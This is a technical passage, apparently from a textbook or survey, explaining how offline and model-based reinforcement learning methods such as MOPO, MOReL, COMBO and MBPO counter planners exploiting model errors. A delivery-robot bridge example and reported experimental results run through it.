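Wang and colleagues distinguish exploitation from merely meeting an unfamiliar state. If a landslide forces the robot onto a track it has no records of, its predictions may be too high or too low, because nobody chose the track for its predicted value. When a planner searches through many tracks, it selects for predictions that are too high. A planner can also ignore uncertainty that the model has correctly estimated, in which case the planner should be changed, since the model already provides the necessary information.

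In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to a fixed set of records from simulated robots, then improved a policy inside the model without any safeguard. At first this worked about as well as established methods. But in three of the four tasks, the policy's real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred steps of improvement. The data had not changed, so the likely cause is that the policy had become better at exploiting the model's errors.

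### A penalty on reward

An agent that gathers its own data can discover that it has overestimated an action by trying it. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot test its estimates before deployment. The usual remedy is pessimism, in which the agent judges each action by the worse outcomes consistent with the data.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, put the pessimism into the reward. Their method, Model-based Offline Policy Optimization, trains a policy inside the learned model but replaces each predicted reward with

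$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The theory requires $u$ to be at least as large as the model's true transition error at every pair of state and action. If the rewards are known and lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, setting $\lambda = \gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ charges for the greatest loss that each error could cause. The penalised value of a policy is then never higher than its true value, and the best policy under the penalty, $\hat\pi$, satisfies

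$$V^{\hat\pi} \ge \max_\pi\big[V^\pi - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big].$$

Here $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ that the policy $\pi$ accumulates in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the model may undervalue $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$.

For the robot, $\lambda$ is 198. If the model has no error on the road, the theorem guarantees a policy worth at least 100. After five safe crossings, $p$ could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level, so the penalty is about 89 per crossing and the robot stays on the road. Ignoring the small error in the day's reward, it will cross only if $2 - 198u > 1$, so $u$ must be below 1/198. If it knew $p$, it should accept a risk of up to 1/101. The penalty is stricter because it is based on a possible loss of 200 per collapse, the highest value any state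 could have, whereas a robot on the road has a future worth 100. Showing that $p$ is below 1/198 takes 592 safe crossings, while showing that it is below 1/101 takes 302.

In practice, nobody can guarantee that $u$ is large enough for a neural network. Yu and colleagues trained several networks, each predicting a next state and a spread around it, and used the largest predicted spread as $u$. They say that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave $\lambda$ for the user to choose. The spread is also an odd measure of ignorance, because it is mainly meant to capture randomness in the environment. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original work tried only this estimate, and later researchers tried several other ensemble-based estimates in MOPO.

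### A state with no way back

MOReL, from Kidambi and colleagues, divides state-action pairs more sharply, into *known* and *unknown*. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model's transition error there is at most $\alpha$, and unknown otherwise. The method then builds a pessimistic version of the model in which every unknown pair leads to an extra absorbing state called HALT, where the agent receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.

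Suppose the bridge is unknown and $\kappa = 2$. A planned crossing earns 2 today and is followed by a future worth $-200$, so its value is $2 - 0.99 \times 200 = -196$, and the robot takes the road. A pair can be unknown even if the model predicts it correctly, because the label depends on what the agent can guarantee. A pair can also be known without appearing in the records, if the model generalises reliably from similar cases.

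The value in the pessimistic model is only approximately a lower bound on the true value, because MOReL does not penalize small errors inside the known region. Ignoring errors about where the agent starts, it can exceed the true value by up to $2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. For the robot, this limit is about 40 even when $\alpha = 0.001$.

Pessimism also has a price, which depends on $T$, the time at which the best policy would first enter the unknown region. Besides the model's errors, the agent may lose up to

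$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,E\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

compared with that policy. If the best policy enters the unknown region only after 500 days, this comes to 2.6. If it crosses the unknown bridge on the first morning, the limit is 400, which guarantees nothing because no policy is worth more than 200. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the records can do much better.

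Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's gradual penalty has an advantage over a hard boundary because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. That is a good argument when the agent can return. On the bridge, the gradual penalty is safe only if $u$ is large enough to reflect the chance that the robot won't return.

In their experiments, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and measured the greatest distance between any two of the networks' predictions for a given state-action pair. They treated the pair as unknown if this distance exceeded a chosen threshold.

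### A penalty on values

Both methods need a good estimate of the model's error. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that such estimates are often unreliable for neural networks and that an agent can be pessimistic without one. Their method learns a value estimate $Q(s,a)$ by repeatedly minimising

$$\beta\big(E_{\rho}[Q] - E_{D}[Q]\big) + \tfrac12\,E_{d_f}\big[(Q - y)^2\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of pairs in imagined rollouts of the current policy, $D$ is the recorded data, and $d_f$ is a mixture in which a share $f$ of the pairs come from $D$. The target $y$ is the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state. The squared term makes $Q$ match these targets. The term with $\beta$ lowers the values of pairs from imagined rollouts and raises the values of pairs from $D$.

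If the values are stored in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)},$$

where $d$ is the distribution of pairs in the records. Suppose that crossings make up 0.5% of the records and all of the imagined steps, and that $f$ is one half. Each crossing then incurs a penalty of $\beta \times 0.995/0.5025$, or 1.98 when $\beta = 1$. If the model estimates $p$ at zero, the value of always crossing falls from 200 to about 2.

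The formula's penalty depends on the proportion of safe crossings in the records, which is a weakness. With the same $\beta$, 5,000 safe crossings in a million records would bring the same penalty as five in a thousand, although 5,000 would be strong evidence that the bridge is sound. So the method avoids estimating the model's error directly, but it still needs a suitable $\beta$.

How such settings are chosen affects safety. The COMBO paper notes that researchers commonly chose them by running policies in the real environment, which defeats the purpose of learning from records alone. In the bridge example, robots would have to cross the bridge to determine how cautious they should be. COMBO's rule uses only the recorded data and the model, and selects the setting that best keeps the values of imagined pairs below those of recorded ones.

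### What the experiments found

Most of the tests used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data in which a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. MOPO got the highest average score on six of the 12 combinations of robot and dataset that Yu and colleagues tested. It did best with varied data, such as the replay buffer of an agent in training. It did badly with data from a single half-trained policy, scoring 17.8 on a simulated walking robot, while a model-free method that stays close to the behaviour policy scored 81.3. The team suspected that the lack of variety in the recorded actions made it harder to learn a model that generalised.

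The MOPO paper also tested whether an agent could learn a task that its data did not demonstrate. One dataset came from a simulated cheetah learning to run, with the rewards rewritten so that the agent had to jump. MOPO earned 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the same kind of agent without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. In another task, a four-legged robot trained to run straight ahead had to run at an angle. MOPO earned 2,531, the agent without the penalty earned 14, and the best recorded episode earned 2,312. So pessimism did not keep the agent from improving on its data.

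Kidambi and colleagues reported that MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations from an older set of tests. On D4RL, MOReL averaged 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for CQL, the model-free method on which COMBO builds. Kidambi and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the data. On a simulated hopping robot, MOReL scored 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with data from a random one. The COMBO paper reported that COMBO had the highest score in 9 of 12 D4RL settings.

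These comparisons are uneven, partly because MOPO and MOReL take many of the scores for competing methods from other papers. The scores are also average returns in simulators, where a fall does no harm, so they do not measure how often a policy does irreversible damage.

Later researchers have kept the basic designs of MOPO and MOReL. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses both to explain pessimism in offline model-based learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a different policy-learning algorithm to train controllers for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a new kind of model and stops imagined rollouts much as MOReL does. This continued use does not establish which current method performs best.

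The method in that last paper gives a stopped rollout a future value of 0 instead of a large negative one. Whether this is pessimistic depends on how the designers set the rewards. For the robot, it is pessimistic enough, because a crossing followed by nothing is worth 2 and the road is worth 100. But if every reward were negative, as when an agent is penalized for each day until it finishes a job, a future value of 0 would be the best possible. The planner would then favor plans that lead to unknown states, because reaching one ends the rollout.

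Dreamer 4, the agent that learned from recordings to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, is a more ambitious example. The task requires a long sequence of gathering materials and making tools, so its success is good evidence that a learned model can support long tasks without any practice in the real environment. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a failed attempt in Minecraft can simply be repeated. For the delivery robot, the important number would be the share of runs that end in a loss, regardless of how often the other runs succeed.

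### Shorter imagined rollouts

Another approach is to keep the model's rollouts short. Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). The agent samples a real state from its past experience, simulates a few steps from there under its current policy, and adds the results to a separate buffer. It then trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps. Because each rollout is short and starts from a real state, small errors have little time to build up. Even single-step rollouts clearly helped.

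MOPO and COMBO both build on this procedure. However, *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) points out that short rollouts cannot completely prevent exploitation of the model. They also make training slower, because MBPO needs 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as the model-free algorithm it uses.

Short rollouts limit compounding errors but do little about missing data coverage, so the agent can still exploit the model. In the bridge example, one imagined step from the depot already includes the model's whole error about $p$. The model predicts a safe crossing, and the agent then uses its value estimate for a working robot in place of further imagined steps.

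A fixed length is also wasteful, because a model may be accurate for many steps in one direction and wrong after a single step in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) introduced MACURA, which adapts the length of each rollout by stopping it when the model's estimated epistemic uncertainty at a step reaches a threshold. Rollouts can therefore run longer on the road than on the bridge, if the uncertainty estimate distinguishes the two.

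A later method, Infoprop, adds a second stopping rule. It keeps a running total of the information about the environment lost to the model's uncertainty, and ends the rollout when this total passes a limit. This stops rollouts in which every step looks acceptable but many small errors have accumulated.

Infoprop also changes how an ensemble, a group of models trained to do the same job, produces a rollout. A common method picks one member at random for every step. This turns disagreement between models into randomness in the rollout, just as averaging did for the gate that opens either at every push or never. Infoprop instead combines the members' predictions into one estimate of the environment's own randomness and tracks their disagreement separately.

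Frauenknecht and colleagues present both rules as one framework in their June 2026 position paper, which also describes using it on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that is hard to balance. Between rounds of driving, a computer used the robot's data to retrain the model and improved the policy in simulation. After 11 minutes of real driving, the learned policy raced substantially better than a controller that planned with conventional methods, and nobody had to build a physics simulator first. But the robot could act on its model's mistakes and then correct them with the new data it collected, which is not possible at the bridge.

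### When every model agrees and is wrong

Most of these methods depend on an ensemble. In the usual design, each member is a neural network that predicts a next state and the random spread around it. Each member trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, and often starts from different random weights. The spread within each member's prediction represents aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement between members represents epistemic uncertainty, on the assumption that they would agree if they had enough data.

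The reasoning does not work in reverse, because agreement can have other causes. Suppose each member of the ensemble is a simple table of frequencies built from a resampled version of the 1,000 recorded days with five safe crossings. A resampled version contains five crossings on average, all of them safe, because resampling cannot produce a collapse that is absent from the records. About one version in 150 contains no crossings and gives no estimate. Every other member estimates $p$ at exactly zero, so these members agree completely, but they are all wrong if $p$ is 0.05.

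This removes the protection that MOPO and MOReL offer in theory. The disagreement and the predicted spread are both zero, so MOPO subtracts no penalty, MOReL classifies the bridge as known, and the robot crosses under either method. With a valid error bound, both methods would have kept it on the road. COMBO with $\beta = 1$ would still penalise crossing because crossings are rare in the records, but it would also do so if the bridge were sound.

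Neural networks usually disagree somewhat more than tables do, because different starting weights lead to different guesses where data are scarce. But their disagreement can still be smaller than the error the data allow, which for five safe crossings is up to 45 percentage points. Members can also share an error. If the records leave out the weight of the robot's load, no member can learn that heavy loads are dangerous, however many there are. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore treat epistemic uncertainty as a good guide to error only if the networks are flexible enough to represent the truth.

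*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examines a further problem with models that learn from images. The study used the kind of recurrent model found in earlier Dreamer agents, which compresses images into an internal state and predicts rollouts in that compressed form. The researchers trained the model on four simulated control tasks and added an ensemble of five predictors to measure uncertainty. They then had the model predict 50 steps at a time and ran the same actions in the simulator for comparison.

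When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement was appropriately high at first. It soon fell to the level of familiar states, even though the gap between the imagined and the real robot remained large. The imagined rollouts appeared to drift back towards situations common in training, where the predictors agree. The model also consistently predicted more reward than the actions earned in the simulator, possibly because the trained agent also did well in those familiar situations.

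This is a serious problem for any rule that stops a rollout when uncertainty rises, because here uncertainty falls as the rollout goes wrong. The evidence for the drift is mostly visual, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation that needs more work. The results also do not establish whether Dreamer 4 behaves the same way. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that researchers have studied uncertainty in such models too little.

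### Confidence in the plans that a planner selects

A model is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. For example, about 1% of the events to which it gives a 1% probability should happen. Wang and colleagues conclude from calibration studies that the stated uncertainty of learned models can be inaccurate and that this affects planning. They add that none of the direct evidence they examined establishes calibration on rare hazards. The COMBO paper reports that uncertainty estimates were also inaccurate when the task required behaviour unlike the recorded behaviour.

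Better calibration on average would not be enough, because a planner does not choose its plans at random. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 bridges a 1% chance of collapse, and exactly ten of them will collapse, so the model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. Suppose also that the builders saved money by making some bridges short and light, so that all ten bad bridges are among the 20 that offer the quickest routes. A planner that looks for quick routes will choose from those 20, where the real risk is 50% but the model still predicts 1%.

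Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal this problem, for the same reason it did not reveal the error about the delivery robot's bridge. Researchers would have to let the planner choose plans, then compare the model's confidence in those plans with what happens when an agent carries them out. For dangerous plans, they would need a simulator or another source of outcomes that does not rely on the model under test.

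Few experiments seem to measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans then selected from its predictions. Wang and colleagues found only limited evidence from such experiments among the 163 works their survey cites. They describe the gap as a limit of that collection, so other studies may exist. Without both measurements, a low accident rate could mean that the model correctly predicted which actions were dangerous, or only that nothing in the tests led the planner to choose them.

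## Keeping the model accurate for the policy in use

An agent that keeps collecting data can correct its model's mistakes, as the Mini Wheelbot did between rounds of driving, but off-policy error can remain. The replay buffer keeps all the older records, and standard training samples evenly from the whole buffer. After 20 rounds of equal length, the latest round makes up only 5% of it. The agent then uses the refitted model to change its policy, so even the newest records come from the previous policy.

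Another problem is that training usually adjusts the model to maximise likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded outcomes, rather than the agent's return. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its name.

The two objectives can conflict in the bridge example. Suppose that the behaviour policy crosses the bridge on 0.5% of days, that the true chance of collapse $p$ is 0.05, and that the owners have to choose between two models. One slightly overestimates the danger of the road, and the other greatly underestimates the danger of the bridge.

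| | Cautious model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Daily risk of loss on the road (truly 0) | 0.001 | 0 |
| Risk of loss per crossing (truly 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Average log-likelihood lost per day, compared with a perfect model | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| Predicted value of the road | 90.9 | 100 |
| Predicted value of the bridge | 31.9 | 181.8 |
| Real value of the policy that looks best | 100 | 31.9 |

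Maximum likelihood selects the confident model, and more data from the same behaviour policy would not change that. The robot would then cross every day and get less than a third of the value it could have had.

### Likelihood and reward in experiments

Lambert and colleagues measured how closely the two objectives agree. They used PETS, an agent that fits an ensemble of neural networks and plans with it at every step. Its runs supplied 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a cart moves to control a pole hinged to it, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. For each model, they computed the likelihood it assigned to three kinds of data and compared this with the reward the agent earned when planning with that model, averaged over ten trials.

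The expert data came from near-perfect runs, and the on-policy data came from the end of a PETS trial that had solved the task. The third kind of data covered the whole space of states and actions, with an even grid for cartpole and random samples for half-cheetah.

| Data used to score the models | Correlation with reward, cartpole | Correlation with reward, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
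| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

These numbers would be close to 1 if likelihood reliably predicted reward. In cartpole, accuracy over the whole space was almost unrelated to reward, presumably because most of the grid lies where a competent agent never goes. Likelihood on expert data predicted reward best in cartpole and worst in half-cheetah, where the rewards fell into two clusters. Lambert and colleagues link the clusters to a type of failure in the early trials that the robot could not recover from.

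However, correlations can understate a relationship because they measure how well a straight line fits. The reward in cartpole cannot rise above about 180, so once an agent reaches that level, a better model cannot increase its reward.

A further experiment avoids this difficulty. The team took a cartpole model that achieved a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that two models can fit the same data equally well and still lead to very different rewards. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the worse model, because the team searched for that model deliberately.

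Part of the mismatch may come from how researchers test models. They usually average over shuffled single steps, although a planner compares whole rollouts. Likelihood correlated slightly more strongly with reward when Lambert and colleagues computed it on unbroken stretches of a trajectory.

There is a theoretical objection to blaming likelihood. Wei and colleagues point out that one-step records contain everything a Bayesian agent needs to learn the model and choose a policy. Such an agent would keep track of every model that the data still allow, including the cautious one above, and take all of them into account when acting. Doing that exactly is generally intractable, so the mismatch comes from fitting one or a few limited models and then planning as though they were right.

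### Mixing current and exploratory data

The most direct remedy is to collect data from the policy in use. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this achieves. They began with the simpler procedure of fitting a model once to data from an exploration distribution $\nu$ over states and actions, then planning with it. Written for rewards instead of costs, their result is that the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, for every other policy $\pi'$,

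$$V^{\hat\pi} \ge V^{\pi'} - \epsilon_{\text{plan}} - (\kappa_{\hat\pi} + \kappa_{\pi'})\,\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,E_\nu[\mathrm{TV}].$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the amount by which the planner falls short of $\pi'$ inside the model, and $E_\nu[\mathrm{TV}]$ is the model's average transition error on the training distribution $\nu$. Each $\kappa$ is the earlier coverage ratio with $\nu$ in place of the behaviour policy. The rewards are known.

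The dependence on $\kappa_{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, because an agent can't be expected to match policies that spend their time where it has very little data. The dependence on $\kappa_{\hat\pi}$ is the problem, because no one can know in advance which policy the planner will choose, and model exploitation makes it likely to choose one that visits poorly covered regions. Uniform exploration is then often the safest choice of $\nu$, but with it the coverage ratios can grow with the number of states and actions.

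Ross and Bagnell's iterative method removes $\kappa_{\hat\pi}$ from the guarantee. In each round, the agent draws half of its new records from $\nu$ and half from its current policy, adds them to its earlier records, refits the model and plans again. Since the current policy supplies half of the new batch, the model's average error under that policy is at most twice its average error on the batch.

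The model must predict each batch well *before* training on it, because the policy that produced the batch was chosen with the old model. The guarantee therefore assumes a "no-regret" learner, where regret is measured in prediction error rather than lost reward. Over many rounds, the learner's average error on each new batch approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If some available model predicts all the data well, and $\nu$ resembles what a near-optimal policy would visit, the method finds a near-optimal policy. The model class does not have to contain the true dynamics, a considerable advantage over older guarantees. Ross and Bagnell report that the approach also performed better in practice, in tests on simulated helicopter aerobatics.

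The theory's sampling scheme is inefficient. To sample from the discounted occupancy, the agent restarts, runs its policy, stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and records only the last transition. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that takes 100 steps per record on average. Each record also requires a restart, which the delivery robot cannot do.

In the bridge example, if the first model sets $p$ to zero, the robot crosses every day, and its own data will correct the model only when the bridge collapses. If the first model makes the bridge look too dangerous to cross, the robot's own half of the data contains no crossings. Only data from the exploration distribution $\nu$ can then correct the mistake, and someone has to decide to include the bridge in it.

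### Weighting old records

An agent can also make better use of the data it already has. *Live in the Moment*, by Wang and colleagues, changes how often training samples from each past policy. The weight of an old policy $\pi_i$ is inversely proportional to its average distance from the current policy $\pi_c$:

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\xi_i}, \qquad \xi_i = E_s\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_c(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

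The current policy's distance from itself is zero, so a separate rule gives it at least as much weight as any other.

Suppose the robot has 1,000 days of records from each of three old policies, which crossed the bridge on 0.5%, 10% and 50% of days. It now crosses on 60% of days. The distances are 0.595, 0.5 and 0.1, and the weights of the old policies relative to one another come to 12%, 15% and 73%. Because the weights are uneven, these 3,000 days estimate an average only as precisely as about 1,750 equally weighted days would. The need for enough data is also why Wang and colleagues don't train on the current policy alone, although their bound would favour it. Each policy acts too briefly to supply enough.

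They added this rule to MBPO, the method that trains on short imagined rollouts, and ran it on six simulated robots with eight random seeds each. The new version learned faster than the other methods on five of the robots, up to twice as fast, and was competitive on the sixth. They also compared it with a cruder rule that reduces the weight of each policy as it ages. The table gives the average scores, and its middle column shows the cruder rule with the best of four decay rates.

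| Robot | Even sampling (MBPO) | Weighting by age | Weighting by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

On Humanoid, favouring recent data alone produced more than half of the gain. Measuring the distance between policies added the rest and increased training time only from 70.8 to 72.0 hours. The model's errors under the current policy also fell, both for single steps and over longer rollouts, which suggests the method works for the intended reason.

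Distance between policies only approximates the difference in which states and actions they visit. A more exact approach would weight every record by the ratio of occupancies, $\bar d^{\pi}(s,a)/\bar d^{D}(s,a)$, where $D$ is the whole buffer. The weighted average error on the data then equals the average error under the current policy, so training minimises the quantity that appears in the simulation identity. Wang and colleagues avoided such ratios because they are difficult to estimate from limited data. The estimates are also least reliable for state-action pairs with few records, and those pairs get very large weights. Neither scheme helps if the robot has never crossed the bridge, because the buffer then contains no crossings to weight.

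### Correcting predictions or conditioning on the policy

Another option is to leave the model alone and correct its predictions with recent errors. Suppose that the robot was in state $s$ yesterday, took action $a$ and reached $s'$. For a similar state $x$ and action $b$ today, a model $f$ that predicts a single next state can start from yesterday's result and predict only the difference:

$$\hat x' = s' + f(x, b) - f(s, a).$$

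If the robot repeats yesterday's action in yesterday's state, the two model terms cancel and the corrected prediction equals the observed outcome. The correction also removes any constant bias in the model. For example, if the model predicts that a throttle setting moves the robot 1 metre, but the robot actually moves 1.1 metres, the correction adds 0.1 metres. For a slightly higher setting, this changes the prediction from 1.05 metres to 1.15.

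This correction is a sensible way to keep long rollouts of the current policy from drifting, but it becomes less relevant as the new policy moves away from the recorded one. Randomness causes a worse problem, because the correction reproduces the chance outcomes in the recorded data. If the data covered a week of safe bridge crossings, a rollout anchored to them would also show the bridge holding all week, whatever the value of $p$.

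A model can also take a description of the policy as an extra input. This can help a model that leaves something out, though a perfect model would not need it. For example, a crude model might ignore the route and predict only the daily chance of losing the robot. At $p = 0.05$, that chance is 0.5% for a policy that crosses on 10% of days and 2.5% for one that crosses on half of them, so no single number is right for both. If the model receives the share of days on which the policy crosses, it can learn that the risk is 5% of that share.

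To learn this, the model needs records from policies that behave differently. If they all behaved alike, the extra input would never vary, and the model could not learn its effect. The prediction for "always cross" also assumes that the pattern continues beyond the policies on record. It does here, but it would not if heavy use weakened the bridge, and we could not detect that from the older records.

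### Models that preserve values

Value-equivalent models change the training objective, whereas the remedies so far change the data or the inputs. The model is trained so that planning with it gives the same values as planning in the real environment, and it doesn't have to predict everything accurately. Wei and colleagues surveyed 46 papers on objective mismatch and found that value equivalence was the most common approach.

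The idea follows from the simulation identity, in which a transition error matters only through its effect on value. One possible training loss squares that effect and averages it over the data:

$$E_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[\hat T(s'\mid s,a) - T(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,V(s')\Big)^2\Big].$$

The cautious and confident models again provide an example, with a value of 100 for a working robot and 0 for a lost one. The cautious model's mistake about the road changes the predicted value by 0.1 on nearly every day, for an average squared error of 0.010. The confident model's mistake about the bridge changes it by 4.9 on one day in 200, for an average squared error of 0.118. The cautious model is therefore better under this objective, although it was worse under likelihood. This result depends on the squaring, which gives extra weight to rare, large errors. With absolute errors, the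 averages are 0.099 for the cautious model and 0.024 for the confident one, so the confident model has the lower error.

The true $T$ in this formula is unknown, so we use the recorded next states instead. If the data contain five crossings and all were safe, the model with $p$ near zero will fit them best under every version of the loss. Changing the loss affects how much each kind of mistake counts, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the recorded data do not show.

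MuZero, a planning agent, predicts rewards, values and actions without reconstructing its observations. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of world-model safety that rewards, tasks and search targets largely determine what such models preserve, so the models may omit facts or alternative outcomes that matter for safety. For example, suppose a delivery robot's model was trained on delivery rewards and left out pedestrians. If the owners later decided to penalise splashing them, the robot would have to collect new data before it could account for the penalty.

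On five of the six robots in *Live in the Moment*, distance weighting outperformed other methods, including VaGraM, a value-equivalent method also built on MBPO. But the tests kept the reward and the environment fixed and did not measure safety or transfer to new tasks, so the results do not settle which method to choose.

### When a planner and a policy network disagree

Even a single agent can contain two policies. In TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, a planner uses a learned model at decision time to search a short distance ahead, then adds an estimate of terminal value for the state it reaches. Designs like this have a mismatch if the planner chooses the actions, and so produces the data, while the value estimate is for a separate policy network that acts without planning.

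Suppose that the robot's planner looks one day ahead with a model that correctly puts $p$ at 0.05. The value estimate is a table, and its entry for crossing starts at an arbitrary 150. The policy network picks whichever action has the higher entry. The planner takes the road, so the only updates come from road trips:

$$Q(\text{road}) \leftarrow 1 + 0.99\,Q(\text{bridge}) = 149.5.$$

The network assigns a higher value to the bridge (150) than to the road (149.5). The planner computes 149.5 for the road and $0.95 \times (2 + 0.99 \times 150) = 143.0$ for the bridge, so it chooses the road. Since the robot never crosses the bridge, the entry of 150 never changes.

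The planner makes the right choice here, but it values the road at 149.5 when the road is worth 100. Choosing between two depots, it could favour the one with the higher untested estimate. More data from the planner would not correct the error, because the error concerns an action that only the policy network would take.

A constraint can bring the two policies closer. Training might reward the policy network for high estimated values and penalise it for choosing actions unlike the planner's. If the penalty keeps the network on the road, the update becomes $Q(\text{road}) = 1 + 0.99\,Q(\text{road})$, which gives the correct value of 100. However, the constraint also limits the network to modest improvements on the planner. If the constraint is too strong, the network also copies actions that the planner chose early in training, when its model was still poor.

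### Limiting each policy update

Instead of making the model follow the policy, an agent can keep the policy close to the region where the model is accurate. One rule requires that, in every state, the new policy take each action at most $c$ times as often as the old one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \le c\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s).$$

After each limited update to the policy, the agent collects new data and refits the model before updating again. The model therefore never has to predict the consequences of a policy very different from the one that produced its latest data.

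However, small differences multiply over a rollout. Under this rule, a sequence of 100 actions can become up to $c^{100}$ times as likely as before, which is about 2.7 times for $c = 1.01$ and about $10^{30}$ times for $c = 2$. A guarantee that covers every environment therefore has to keep updates very small when the horizon is long, so the agent improves slowly.

The rule also cannot introduce a new action, since any multiple of zero is zero. A robot that has never crossed the bridge will therefore never cross it. This protects the robot if the model is wrong about the bridge, but it also leaves the model's errors uncorrected.

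Suppose the robot starts by crossing on 0.5% of days and doubles that share after every 1,000 days. Each new policy has plenty of relevant records, as measured by the coverage ratio. At $p = 0.05$, however, the robot has only a 3% chance of surviving the next three rounds, at shares of 1%, 2% and 4%. Gradual updates keep the model's predictions relevant, and they would give the robot time to notice the danger and go back to crossing less often if it could survive a failure, but when the first informative failure is fatal, they mostly delay it.

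### Specialised and general models

Most of these methods make the model more accurate for the current policy but worse in some other respect. This tradeoff would not arise with unlimited capacity and data. Real models have to divide a limited amount of both, and there is evidence that favoring either side makes the other worse.

Irrelevant data can slow learning. When Lambert and colleagues added up to 20,000 random transitions from one part of the cartpole task to the training data, the agent took longer to learn. They also tried weighting each record by how close it lay to an expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it is impractical in general because nobody knows the best trajectory in advance. Performance declined when the training points lay too close to the expert's trajectory, because the planner's partly random choices led the agent slightly off it, where the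 model was unreliable.

A model trained on a narrow range of data also transfers poorly. In another test, Lambert and colleagues took models trained to bring the cart to the centre of the track and used them to plan moves to other positions. The planner worked well for nearby targets and worse for distant ones, where there was less training data, even though the physics was the same everywhere on the track.

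In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) compares an agent whose world model is accurate only around its current policy to a commuter who has driven only one route through a new city. The commuter's mental map works until the road closes, but it doesn't help in finding another route. Balloch argues that agents of the Dreamer family have this weakness because longer training makes the world model fit the dynamics around the current policy ever more closely.

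His experiments partly support the argument. In one small grid world, the key that opened the door changed, and a Dreamer agent adapted faster than PPO, a standard model-free method. In another, deadly lava became safe to walk on, which opened a shortcut that PPO found but Dreamer did not find in any of three runs. The difference may be whether the old policy stopped working. After the key changed, the agent began to fail and had to collect new data, but after the lava became safe, the old route still earned its reward, so nothing led the agent to try the lava again.

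Balloch's own remedy, dual-objective priority sampling, selects training data separately for the world model, the value estimate and the policy. The world model gets 80% of its records from a rule that favours those it has seldom trained on or recently predicted badly, and 20% at random from the whole buffer. The agent trains its value estimate on imagined rollouts where the estimate was most wrong, and its policy on those where the estimate was most accurate. When a simulated walker's thighs suddenly became shorter, the agent adapted about 1.5 times as fast as it did with uniform sampling. It adapted no faster than with the existing rule for favouring new and badly predicted records, but its results varied less between runs. Balloch notes that the gains differ considerably between kinds of change.

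Specialisation creates another problem when some actions are dangerous. To reject a hazard, an agent needs accurate predictions about an action that its policy does not take. Suppose that a fleet of robots crossed the bridge 20 times and lost one robot in a collapse, so the survivors switched to the road. As they keep using the road, their policy moves further from the one that produced the record of the collapse, and a rule that gives more weight to data close to the current policy will keep reducing that record's weight. A table of frequencies would still put the risk at 1 in 20, but a neural network uses shared parameters to predict outcomes for the road and the bridge. Once errors about the bridge barely affect the training loss, the network's prediction for the bridge can drift until crossing looks attractive again.

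The designers could prevent this by reserving a fixed share of every training batch for records of hazards, however old, just as Ross and Bagnell reserve half of each new batch for exploration. The model would then be slightly less accurate about daily deliveries, which seems worthwhile when losing the robot would be irreversible. However, this works only if someone has recorded the hazard.

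## Judging an untried policy from recorded data

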